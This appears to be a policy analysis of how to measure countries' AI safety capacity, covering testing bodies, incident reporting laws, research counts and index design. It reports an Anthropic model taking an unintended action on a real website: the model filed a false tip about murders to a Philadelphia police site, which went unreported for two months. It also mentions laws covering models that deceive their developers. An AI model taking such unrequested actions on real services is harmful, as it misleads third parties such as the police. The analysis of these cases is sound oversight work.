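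Several governments built safety capacity even though the main rankings did not count it at the time. The United Kingdom and the United States set up safety institutes in 2023, and Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own. The Beijing group's *Global Index for AI Safety*, which counts such institutes, did not appear until February 2025.

The rankings left out safety institutes both in 2023, when interest in AI safety was growing, and in early 2025, when many governments turned towards competition, so the omission alone can't explain the change.

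*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes this shift away from safety. The G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety". The United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The United States also renamed its institute and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Kraus names the Trump administration's influence as the chief cause, along with geopolitical competition, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success, but does not list rankings as a cause.

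France is the best example of industry pressure. It proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French company Mistral raised 105 million euros. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that the Act could "kill" the company. The reversal came before Donald Trump's re-election, so American policy cannot explain it, and France's rank does not seem to explain it either.

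Kraus does not test these causes against one another, and the absence of rankings from the list does not rule them out as a cause. Rankings could have a small indirect effect by making AI look like a race. Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Governments with rank targets neglect whatever the index leaves out, and start work on it after the index adds it | Uzbekistan's targets omit safety, but this has other plausible causes |
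| American influence | Allies change course after January 2025, especially those that depend most on the United States | Several changes fit, but France's came earlier |
| Geopolitical competition | Governments change course after a rival's breakthrough or when they see military uses for AI | American talk of a race grew after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model |
| Industry pressure | Governments change course when an important national AI company objects to rules | France fits well |

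The countries with rank targets are also mostly different from the ones Kraus discusses. The United States was already first in the main rankings, so it had little to gain from trying to rise. Rankings probably matter more to governments with small AI industries, which look to an index for advice on what to do next. These governments had little safety capacity to abandon, so if rankings do any harm there, the more likely harm is that ministries never consider building any.

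The redesign of the Oxford Insights index could help show whether rankings lead governments to build safety capacity. Since December 2025 the index has apparently given some credit for having a safety institute and for joining the international network of institutes. Researchers could compare countries that have a target for this index, such as Uzbekistan and Thailand, with similar countries that don't. If the countries with targets set up institutes or joined the network sooner after the change, and had not been moving faster before it, the ranking probably influenced them. Budget requests or cabinet papers that mention the indicator would be stronger evidence. However, without a published list of indicators, a ministry may not know that a safety institute would raise its country's score.

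## What data exist on national safety capacity

A ministry comparing its safety capacity with other countries' would have to combine data from budget documents, laws, news databases and counts of research papers. These sources cover laws best. They give budgets for some testing bodies, staff numbers for fewer, and almost no information about how well these bodies work.

### Testing bodies compared

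The American and British bodies are the best documented. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British one. According to veda.ng, a personal website, the British institute lists more than 100 technical staff. Most figures for the smaller bodies come from *AI Safety Institute Landscape*, an anonymous web page, and are marked with an asterisk in the table because they need confirmation. A dash means the table's sources give no information, though other sources might.

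| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Computing power | Access to models | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80m | Over 100 technical | — | By agreement with developers | Yes |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | $10–11m | — | — | By agreement with developers | Yes, but reportedly halted in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | — | — | — | Legal powers, enforceable since August 2026 | — |
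| Japan AI Safety Institute | — | — | — | No binding power* | Evaluation guide* |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$10m (about $8m)* | — | — | No binding power* | Testing framework* |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Unreliable figure | Over 30* | — | No binding power* | — |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$10m (about $7m)* | — | — | No binding power* | — |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | ₹20 crore (about $2m), period unclear* | — | — | No binding power* | — |
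| China AI Development and Safety Network | — | — | — | None of its own known; regulators have legal powers | — |

The anonymous page gives the budget of South Korea's institute as 10 to 20 million won a year. That is 7,000 to 14,000 dollars, too little to pay one of its 30 employees. The figure is probably missing some zeros, so the page's other figures may also be wrong.

The empty column for computing power is a serious gap, because testing an AI agent on long tasks can require a lot of computing. Stanford HAI and similar institutions publish figures on public computing. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 China had 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers, Europe and Central Asia had 44, and North America had 41. But these figures don't show how much time safety testers get on the machines, if any.

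AI safety institutes' budgets are hard to compare. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* explains that some governments created new institutes while others extended existing bodies. Singapore's institute began in 2022 as the Digital Trust Centre, so its budget may still cover work other than AI safety. The EU AI Office administers an entire law, and only part of the office tests models. A fair comparison would use only the money each body spends on testing, but few report that separately.

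The European Union has the clearest legal access to developers' models and documents. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine developers that refuse. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, so they have little track record. The British and American institutes have far more testing experience, but they depend on developers' consent. A developer that expects a bad result could refuse, or could offer a version that behaves better than the one its own staff use.

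A search for safety institutes can miss the bodies with legal power over AI companies. China's safety network connects research organisations, but a regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, can require a security assessment before a company offers the public a chatbot that might influence opinion. It can also make the company explain its training data. These assessments deal largely with forbidden content, so they are weak evidence that officials can recognise a model that would help someone make a weapon. Officials could still use the same legal power to require other tests.

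### New names and mandates

The American body has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and took its present name in autumn 2026, after President Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Canada's institute also uses the initials CAISI, so a keyword search could combine the two. The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's annual report still used the first American name and listed the Canadian and South Korean institutes as in development, although the anonymous page dates both to November 2024. The international network of institutes also has a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

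The mandate also changed at the American centre, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: AI adoption in the American economy, foreign adoption of American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries. The centre still evaluates risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it also tracks international competition in AI and represents American interests abroad. A budget figure for the centre therefore includes work that has little to do with safety.

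In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head and that officials were informally reporting to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three senior officials there. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics fear political staff could alter or suppress its findings.

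The centre also stopped publishing test results. In a June letter to the White House, Republican Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had ordered it to stop, and asked that the centre be allowed to publish as much as possible. The halt may not have been complete or immediate, because NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out a week after the first press report of the order. The centre still publishes advice, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system improves someone's ability to do a task. Outsiders can therefore read the centre's advice on how to test models, but not most of its recent test results.

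Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the centre's funding at 11 million dollars and the request for the 2027 fiscal year at 28 million. Even the requested amount would be only about a third of the British budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to 100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

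An existence indicator would have recorded "yes" for the United States throughout this period. Budget, leadership and the number of published tests would have been more informative, and researchers can track all three from public sources.

### American testing that outsiders cannot check

CAISSI leads the unclassified evaluations, but other parts of the American government also test models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Budd, the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

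The order also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It did not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The White House had still not published the text by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

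The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the government's framework for reviewing AI before release, including its text, its legal basis and the names of the government's "trusted partners". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page. One record was the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

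The United States may therefore have much more evaluation capacity than CAISI's budget suggests. The NSA employs many skilled hackers and has enormous computing power. But the framework could also be a short document that few officials have time to apply. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth, because they don't know how many people do the testing, how many models they have examined or whether a result has ever delayed a release.

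We can't judge how much power the government has from the word "voluntary". Lawfare reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This shows that the government can force a company to withdraw a model, but not that it can test models well enough to know when to do so.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since a published test for hacking ability could help attackers or help developers train a model to pass it. Publishing only the number of testers and the number of models tested would reveal much less and still allow a rough comparison with the British institute.

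### How databases collect incidents

The two best-known international sources on AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check whether AI was involved closely enough and whether it caused or nearly caused harm. This review makes the records reliable but slow to produce, and Stanford HAI warns that the database is biased towards English-language media and prominent cases.

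The OECD monitor uses software to collect incidents from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026 alone, compared with 362 in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025. The Beijing group's safety index took 7,979 incidents for 2024 from the OECD monitor, an average of 665 a month, but in Stanford HAI's chart of the same monitor's data, no month up to January 2026 exceeds 435. Stanford HAI counted only events classed as incidents, not hazards, which probably explains much of the difference. The OECD may also have changed how it sorts articles.

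Both databases depend mainly on someone publishing an account of a failure. For a given country, roughly,

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share reported in the media × share the database picks up

Suppose country A has 1,000 failures in a year. People notice half of them, the press covers a fifth of those, and an incident database includes 80 per cent of the covered cases, so it records 80 incidents. Country B has 2,000 failures, but people notice only 20 per cent, the press covers 5 per cent of those, and the database includes 40 per cent of the covered cases because few articles are in English, so it records 8. Country B has twice as many failures as country A but a tenth as many recorded incidents. A researcher who knew these three shares for each country could correct the counts, but nobody has good estimates of them for most countries.

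Surveys of companies don't depend on press coverage, but they have other problems. In a survey that Stanford HAI conducted with the consultancy McKinsey, 8 per cent of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those with incidents, the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28 to 18 per cent. This could mean that responses got worse, that incidents became harder to handle or that managers became more honest. The published results are not broken down by country.

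### Duties to report

Legal duties are easier to compare than incident counts because the legal texts are public. NIST's workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal notice to a designated authority, from the continual exchange of safety information and from incident response. The laws below mainly concern reporting.

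| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | SB 53, signed in September 2025 | National rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of these models | Developers of frontier models | Operators of networks |
| What they must report | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious damage to networks, data or services |
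| To whom | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Cyberspace regulators, sector authorities or police |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that follow the voluntary code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 to 4 hours for the more serious incidents |

China has the shortest deadlines, but its rule is about cybersecurity. An AI agent that brought down a hospital's network would probably fall under it, while a chatbot that gave instructions for making poison might not. Separate Chinese rules require providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the authorities. California's law deals most directly with loss of control and is the only one of the three to mention a model that deceives its developer. The European definition covers the widest range of harm.

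None of these rules shows how many incident reports the authorities receive, or how many they investigate. California's emergency office must publish anonymized summaries every year from January 2027, which could provide the first official figures of this kind. They would cover only one American state, but many leading developers have their headquarters there.

The American federal government is still planning its response to AI incidents. *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space*, a presentation by Raunak and Cihon (May 2026), cites the national AI Action Plan, which calls for AI to become part of existing emergency procedures. NIST has since published key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. Guidance like this can help companies that want to prepare, but it doesn't give officials the right to enter a company's offices after an accident.

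### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed such cases of its models taking unintended actions on real websites while staff were testing or using the models. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of these actions as minimal. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

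This case would add at most one to an incident count, and a count of serious harm would leave it out. It almost certainly would not have triggered any of the three reporting duties either, since nobody died, no network failed and the model did not steal anything. The delay is much more worrying than the harm. A model's false statement about a murder case sat on a police website for two months, and the people who could have explained it did not. If the tip had named a real person and a detective had believed it, two months would have been long enough for an arrest.

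Time to detection also helps to estimate how many failures nobody knows about yet. If failures happen at a steady rate, then on average

undetected failures = failures per month × average months to detection

Suppose two companies each have three such failures a month and eventually find all of them, so both record 36 a year. If the first takes two months to find each failure and the second takes two days, the first has about six undetected failures at any moment, while the second has about 0.2, or none on most days. The annual count doesn't show that the first company is far less able to stop a failure before it spreads.

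The measure has weaknesses too. The two months in Philadelphia include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell the police. Better monitoring shortens the first delay, and a legal duty to report can shorten the second. An average also leaves out failures that nobody finds, so a company with very poor monitoring could report a short delay because it catches only a few obvious cases.

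Countries can't yet be compared on how quickly AI failures are noticed and reported to the authorities. That comparison would need the dates when each failure happened, when the developer noticed it and when the authorities heard about it. Reporting laws could require all three. The AI Incident Database dates incidents and the articles about them, so a researcher could calculate how long a failure took to reach the press, but the developer may have known about it for months by then.

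The case also shows how much national incident response depends on private companies. The police had no obvious way to recognise that the tip came from an AI model, so only Anthropic's records could reveal it. The incident became public because Anthropic disclosed it. If a company hid such cases, its country would appear to have had fewer incidents.

### Counting safety papers

Of the three parts of safety capacity, alignment research has the most country data, nearly all of it about research papers. The broadest count is in *AI safety*, part of a database from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University. The order of countries in that count differs from the order in Stanford HAI's latest figures for papers on responsible AI.

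| Count | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory: AI safety articles in English, 2019–2024 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 2,471 |
| Emerging Technology Observatory: a smaller, highly cited set, 2019–2024 | 1,643 | 916 | 313 |
| Stanford HAI: responsible AI papers at six conferences, 2024 | 788 | 322 | — |
| Stanford HAI: responsible AI papers at six conferences, 2025 | 394 | 812 | 103 |

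The two sources contradict each other less than they seem to. The Observatory's figures stop in 2024, when the United States also led Stanford HAI's count. Stanford HAI also puts the United States first for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. In the Observatory's data, Chinese output grew by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent for the United States. China may well have overtaken the United States in annual output since then, but six conferences are too few to be sure.

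The Observatory's country table leaves out articles in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so it probably understates the work done in China, Japan and South Korea. The Beijing group's count, which used a different database and different keywords, put China slightly ahead of the United States.

The definition of "safety" may matter even more. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that Georgetown's researchers deliberately chose a broad definition that went beyond existential risk. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* highlighted clusters of research that included data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias. These subjects are worthwhile, but most of this work would not help people supervise a model more capable than they are.

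A narrower definition could reverse the order of countries. If 5 per cent of the American articles and 10 per cent of the Chinese ones were about alignment, China would lead by 677 to 591. With the percentages swapped, the United States would lead by 1,183 to 339. The published totals are compatible with either split, so they can't show which country does more alignment research.

Even on the broad definition, safety made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The number of safety articles grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023, but AI research as a whole also grew. For a national comparison, the share and the total measure different things, since a small country may devote an unusually large share of its research to safety and still have too few specialists to staff a testing body.

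Some articles also lack information about where their authors work, so the database can't assign them to a country. The Emerging Technology Observatory advises against using research output alone to draw general conclusions about countries.

### Researchers and public money

Paper counts are a poor substitute for a count of researchers. A team of three can publish more papers in a year than a team of thirty. Many papers have authors in several countries, and the Observatory credits each country with a full article. There seems to be no regular census of alignment researchers by country. Anyone building one would have to decide whether to count a person who spends a day a week on the subject, and whether a Chinese researcher at a British university adds to China's capacity or Britain's.

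Public funding for safety research is just as hard to isolate. Stanford HAI estimates that between 2013 and 2024 the American government spent about 20.4 billion dollars on AI contracts and grants, compared with 1.6 billion for the United Kingdom, 505 million for Germany and 320 million for France. These totals include everything from military software to health projects and don't list safety separately. The safety institutes' budgets don't isolate research spending either, because they also cover testing and advice.

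Some programmes publish a figure for alignment funding. The British institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about 15 million pounds for researchers. The project's partners include Canada's institute as well as companies and charities, so not all of this money is British public spending. Researchers in other countries can also apply. Anyone compiling a table of national funding would therefore need to specify whether they count money by the country that pays or the country where the work takes place.

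### Work inside companies

These counts may miss much of the most relevant research, because it happens inside AI companies. The Observatory's list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes the German engineering firm Robert Bosch, with 93, and the Chinese search company Baidu, with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, although both have large teams working on alignment. They leave some of their research unpublished and post some only on their own websites, which a database of scholarly articles can easily miss.

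Companies have become less open in other respects too. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

Leaving out companies' unpublished safety research probably understates American research the most, since the United States has more leading developers than any other country. But that research may not count as American safety capacity, because a US government tester can't use an unpublished method for detecting deception in a model without the company's help.

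## What an indicator that includes safety would require

A good indicator of safety capacity would measure how often a country's testers find dangerous behaviour in AI models and how quickly its authorities respond to failures. Few governments publish such figures, so anyone compiling an index would have to request new data and organise some tests. Many of the same problems have arisen with older indices of cybersecurity and health security.

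### Eight possible indicators

The indicators in this table cover the three parts of safety capacity. Most of them record performance, and the last column gives an easy way to game each one. Frontier models are the most advanced general-purpose models.

| Part | Indicator | Unit | Source | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Independent tests completed before release | Share of frontier models released in the country that year | Testing bodies' records, developers' release documents | Count a one-day test as complete |
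| | Planted dangers found | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | Blind exercise run by another country's institute | Obtain the test models in advance |
| | Serious findings that the developer fixed before release | Share of serious findings | Testers' follow-up checks | Label awkward findings as minor |
| Incident response | Time from incident to public report | Median days | Dated incident reports | Leave out the slowest cases |
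| | Serious incidents with a published investigation within six months | Share of serious incidents | Regulator's register | Publish a page of generalities |
| | Result of an unannounced response exercise | Hours until the authorities contain a simulated failure | Foreign observers | Choose an easy scenario or warn the staff |
| Alignment research | People working on alignment | Full-time equivalents | Survey of universities, companies and institutes | Relabel people who work on something else |
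| | Alignment methods that an outside team has reproduced | Number per year | Expert panel | Have friendly teams reproduce easy results |

The first indicator needs a minimum standard. Without one, a test would count even if the developer gave testers a weak version of the model for an afternoon. An index could require that testers have at least two weeks with the version the developer plans to release. If developers release 12 frontier models in a country in one year and its testing body meets this standard for nine, the country scores 75 per cent. If budget cuts reduce that number to three, the score falls to 25 per cent, while an existence indicator would still record "yes".

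The second indicator is needed because testers can complete a test and still miss the danger. An institute in another country could prepare 40 models, plant a dangerous behaviour in 20 of them and leave the other 20 unchanged. A testing body that correctly flags 16 of the first 20 (80%) and wrongly flags 2 of the others (10%) scores 80 − 10 = 70. A body that flags all 40 scores 100 − 100 = 0. Without the subtraction, the second body would get the higher score by treating every model as dangerous. The exercise only covers dangers that the organisers know how to plant, so testers who do well on it may still miss one that nobody has thought of.

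The main problem with reporting times is that authorities can leave out slow cases. If they report five incidents after 3, 5, 10, 60 and 200 days, the median is 10 days. If they leave out the two slowest, it falls to 5. The index's staff could search the news for serious incidents that the authorities never reported and enter each one at 365 days. With both missing cases entered, the median would return to 10, so the authorities would gain nothing by leaving them out.

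The alignment indicators are the weakest of the eight. A count of alignment researchers measures effort rather than results, and a method that others have reproduced may still be useless for the most advanced models. But a panel can easily check whether a country has relabelled other researchers as alignment researchers by reviewing a random sample. If the country reports 200 alignment researchers and the panel confirms only 30 of the 50 it samples, a fair estimate is 120.

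### Cybersecurity and the problem of paperwork

One objection to any safety score is that it would reward governments for producing documents. The United Nations agency ITU's Global Cybersecurity Index, which the Beijing group uses in its own safety index, gives this objection some support.

According to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), a country gets 1, 0.5 or 0 points for each question, depending on the evidence it submits. One supporting document can be enough for full marks. The legal questions cover whether laws exist, not how officials apply them. ITU warns that scores "do not indicate how cybersecure a country is or how effective measures are".

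ITU stopped publishing ranks in the 2024 edition, following resolutions by its member states. It now sorts countries into five tiers and gives the number of countries in each.

| Tier | Score | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Role-modelling | 95 to 100 | 46 |
| Advancing | 85 to under 95 | 29 |
| Establishing | 55 to under 85 | 49 |
| Evolving | 20 to under 55 | 56 |
| Building | 0 to under 20 | 14 |

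Forty-six countries, nearly a quarter of the total, are in the top tier. They are unlikely to be equally good at stopping cyberattacks, but the index probably can't show the differences between them once they have adopted the measures it lists. An AI index that counted strategies and institutes could have the same problem within a few years.

The choice of experts matters too. About 90 per cent of the people who set ITU's weights worked for governments, so governments largely decided what their own scores would depend on. ITU also works with countries to improve their scores, for example by helping them draft national cybersecurity strategies and set up response teams. This may well make countries safer, but it means ITU scores some work it helped to produce.

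Tiers remove meaningless differences between neighbours in a table but create new ones at the boundaries. A country with 84 points shares a tier with one that has 55, but not with one that has 85. ITU is keeping the tiers for its next edition. It is collecting answers from August to December 2026 and expects to publish in late 2027, according to its *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026). A delay of about a year would be a serious weakness in an AI index, because developers can release several generations of models in that time.

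*The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026) lists 59 indicators in ten areas, with no points, weights or ranks. It was developed by GCSCC, a research centre at Oxford University that has no role in the Oxford Insights index. The centre consulted more than 200 experts and tried the metric in three countries. The area on incident response covers whether national response systems have the resources to manage AI-related cybersecurity risks, and whether crisis plans take account of AI. A safety index could use both questions and extend them to failures that involve no attacker.

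Other parts of the metric would be less useful. About a dozen of the 59 indicators concern whether someone has considered a subject, such as how AI might improve training programmes, so a ministry could satisfy some of them just by discussing the subject. The metric also has no indicator for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, which is understandable in a cybersecurity tool.

Performance indicators reduce the paperwork problem but do not remove it. A government can raise its detection rate in a blind exercise only by improving its testers or by cheating, and it can cheat only if the organisers help or are careless.

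### Did health security scores predict Covid-19 deaths?

The Global Health Security Index is a rare case in which researchers could compare a preparedness score with a real disaster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published it in late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 spread. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

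In early studies, the index appeared not to predict how well countries handled the coronavirus pandemic. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 rich countries on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests. The United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th, while New Zealand, which ranked 35th in the world on the index, came first. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) also found that neither the index nor a similar set of official evaluations correlated with countries' death rates.

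The first of these studies has serious weaknesses. Its data stop on 15 May 2020, when the virus had barely reached some countries. Recoveries count for a quarter of the result, but the recovery figures are plainly unreliable. New Zealand's recovery rate is 124 per cent, which is impossible, and the United Kingdom's is 0.45 per cent, which must reflect missing records. However, the United Kingdom also had very high deaths per million, so bad data alone do not explain its poor result.

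In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared preparedness scores with death rates in the United Kingdom and major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

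The most favourable evidence comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, because many countries failed to record Covid-19 as a cause of death. They also adjusted for age, since the virus was far more dangerous to old people and rich countries have more of them:

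mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected if Covid-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate

Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before age adjustment and −0.39 after. With income held constant, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. But the association disappeared when the researchers used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They note that these estimates rely more on reported deaths, which may be a good reason to prefer the first set. However, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and a finding that depends on one set of estimates is not very secure.

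Good records can also make a country look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, a later study, found that higher preparedness scores tended to go with slightly more reported deaths. After it adjusted for incomplete data and age, a 10 per cent higher score went with about 10 per cent fewer deaths. The AGILE Index makes the same mistake as the early Covid-19 studies when it deducts points for recorded incidents.

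Wealth is another complication. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) covered 59 countries. Those with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately. This suggests that the index partly measured how rich and well run countries were. It does not show that preparedness was useless, because real effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that a check using pre-pandemic data had supported the index. The share of deaths from communicable diseases was 4.8 per cent lower for every 10 extra points. But richer countries tend to have both higher scores and fewer such deaths.

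The detailed results of Ledesma and colleagues support the same conclusion. The strongest correlation was with government effectiveness (−0.60), a general measure. The correlation for exercising response plans was only −0.12 and was not statistically significant. That indicator credits countries for holding exercises regardless of how well they perform, so the low correlation is weak evidence that exercises don't help. It is a good reason to record how well countries perform in an exercise instead of whether they held one.

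An AI safety index's publishers should therefore check whether its scores predict anything beyond wealth and good government. They could test this among countries with similar incomes. According to the GHS Index website, the health index's team studied whether the 2019 edition had contained the right information and planned to use the findings in later editions.

### Whether anyone can measure safety capacity yet

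These mixed results strengthen the objection that AI safety is too poorly understood to measure. Nobody can run enough tests to show that a model will behave well in every situation, and experts disagree about which dangers matter most. Pandemic specialists struggled to predict deaths from a familiar kind of disaster, and AI specialists will probably do worse because the disasters they study are unfamiliar.

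This is a strong argument against a score meant to show how safe a country is, but a weaker one against measuring capacity. An index can record how many models a government tested or how long a report took, just as a city can time its fire engines without knowing where the next fire will start. These figures would be useful even if nobody could convert them into a probability of disaster.

Comparing testers' reports with the serious flaws that users discover after a model's release could also check an index's indicators without waiting for a catastrophe. If a body with a high detection rate in exercises keeps missing flaws that users find within weeks, the exercises are too easy or too unlike real cases. If bodies with higher exercise scores also miss fewer real flaws, the indicator probably measures something useful.

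Leaving safety out of an index because the data are poor is also a problem, since it gives safety a weight of zero. But including a bad number can be worse if ministers believe it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the safety figures with their uncertainty and keep them out of the total until researchers have tested them.

### Combining strength and safety

Suppose an index gives country A 90 points for competitiveness and 10 for safety, and gives country B 50 for each. The usual method, the arithmetic mean, gives:

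A = (90 + 10) / 2 = 50

B = (50 + 50) / 2 = 50

The countries tie, although A has very little safety capacity. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the square root:

A = √(90 × 10) = 30

B = √(50 × 50) = 50

B now leads by 20 points. A third option is to set a minimum safety score. For example, the index could take the arithmetic mean but withhold the total from any country with fewer than 30 points for safety. A fourth is to publish the two scores side by side without combining them. The table adds country C, which has 90 points for competitiveness and 30 for safety.

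| Method | A | B | C | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 | 60 | One point of strength always makes up for one lost point of safety |
| Geometric mean | 30 | 50 | 52 | Strength can make up for lost safety, but at a higher price when safety is low |
| Arithmetic mean with a minimum of 30 | No total | 50 | 60 | Nothing makes up for safety below 30; above that, points trade one for one |
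| Two separate scores | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 | 90 and 30 | No rate of exchange |

With a geometric mean, the lower a country's safety score, the more competitiveness points it needs to offset the loss of a safety point. If A's safety score falls from 10 to 9, A needs 10 more points for competitiveness to keep its total, because 100 × 9 = 90 × 10. If B's safety score falls from 50 to 49, B needs only about one more point. The method also gives A a good reason to raise its safety score, since ten more points for safety would raise its total by 12.4, while ten more for competitiveness would raise it by only 1.6.

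The geometric mean is better than the arithmetic mean, but countries can still offset a low safety score with high scores elsewhere. C ranks above B despite having 20 fewer points for safety. The method also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Under min-max normalisation, the country with the lowest safety score always gets 0, so its total would be 0 even if it had a competent testing body. An index could avoid this by using fixed scales, such as one point for each per cent of models tested.

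A minimum is easier to defend if safety capacity works only above a certain level. Two testers who can't get access to any model may be no more useful than no testers. Jang and colleagues suggest that pandemic deaths may similarly fall once surveillance and other key capacities reach a working level. But they used a linear model, so they couldn't establish whether such a level exists or where it is. Any minimum for AI would be a judgement, and a country scoring 29 could reasonably object to losing its total while one scoring 30 kept it.

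For now, the best choice is to publish two separate scores, one for a country's AI industry and one for its ability to prevent disasters. Combining them would require deciding how much a strong industry can make up for weak disaster prevention, which is a political question that a statistician should not settle in a formula. With separate scores, readers can see at once when a country has a strong industry but is unprepared for disasters. Investors can use the industry score, and safety ministries can use the other.

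### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries build no frontier models, and it would be wasteful for each of them to set up a laboratory to test other countries' models. They still need to know whether the models their hospitals and banks use are dangerous. Countries without a laboratory can still score on the first indicator if it counts any model for which the government has a full independent test report, whoever ran the test.

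Incident response is harder to leave to others. A foreign institute may know more about a model, but it can't order a local hospital to switch the model off. The indicator should therefore score incident response for every country that uses AI widely. Alignment research is different because researchers anywhere can benefit from a published method. If a small country has no alignment researchers, the indicator should leave that score blank and not deduct points.

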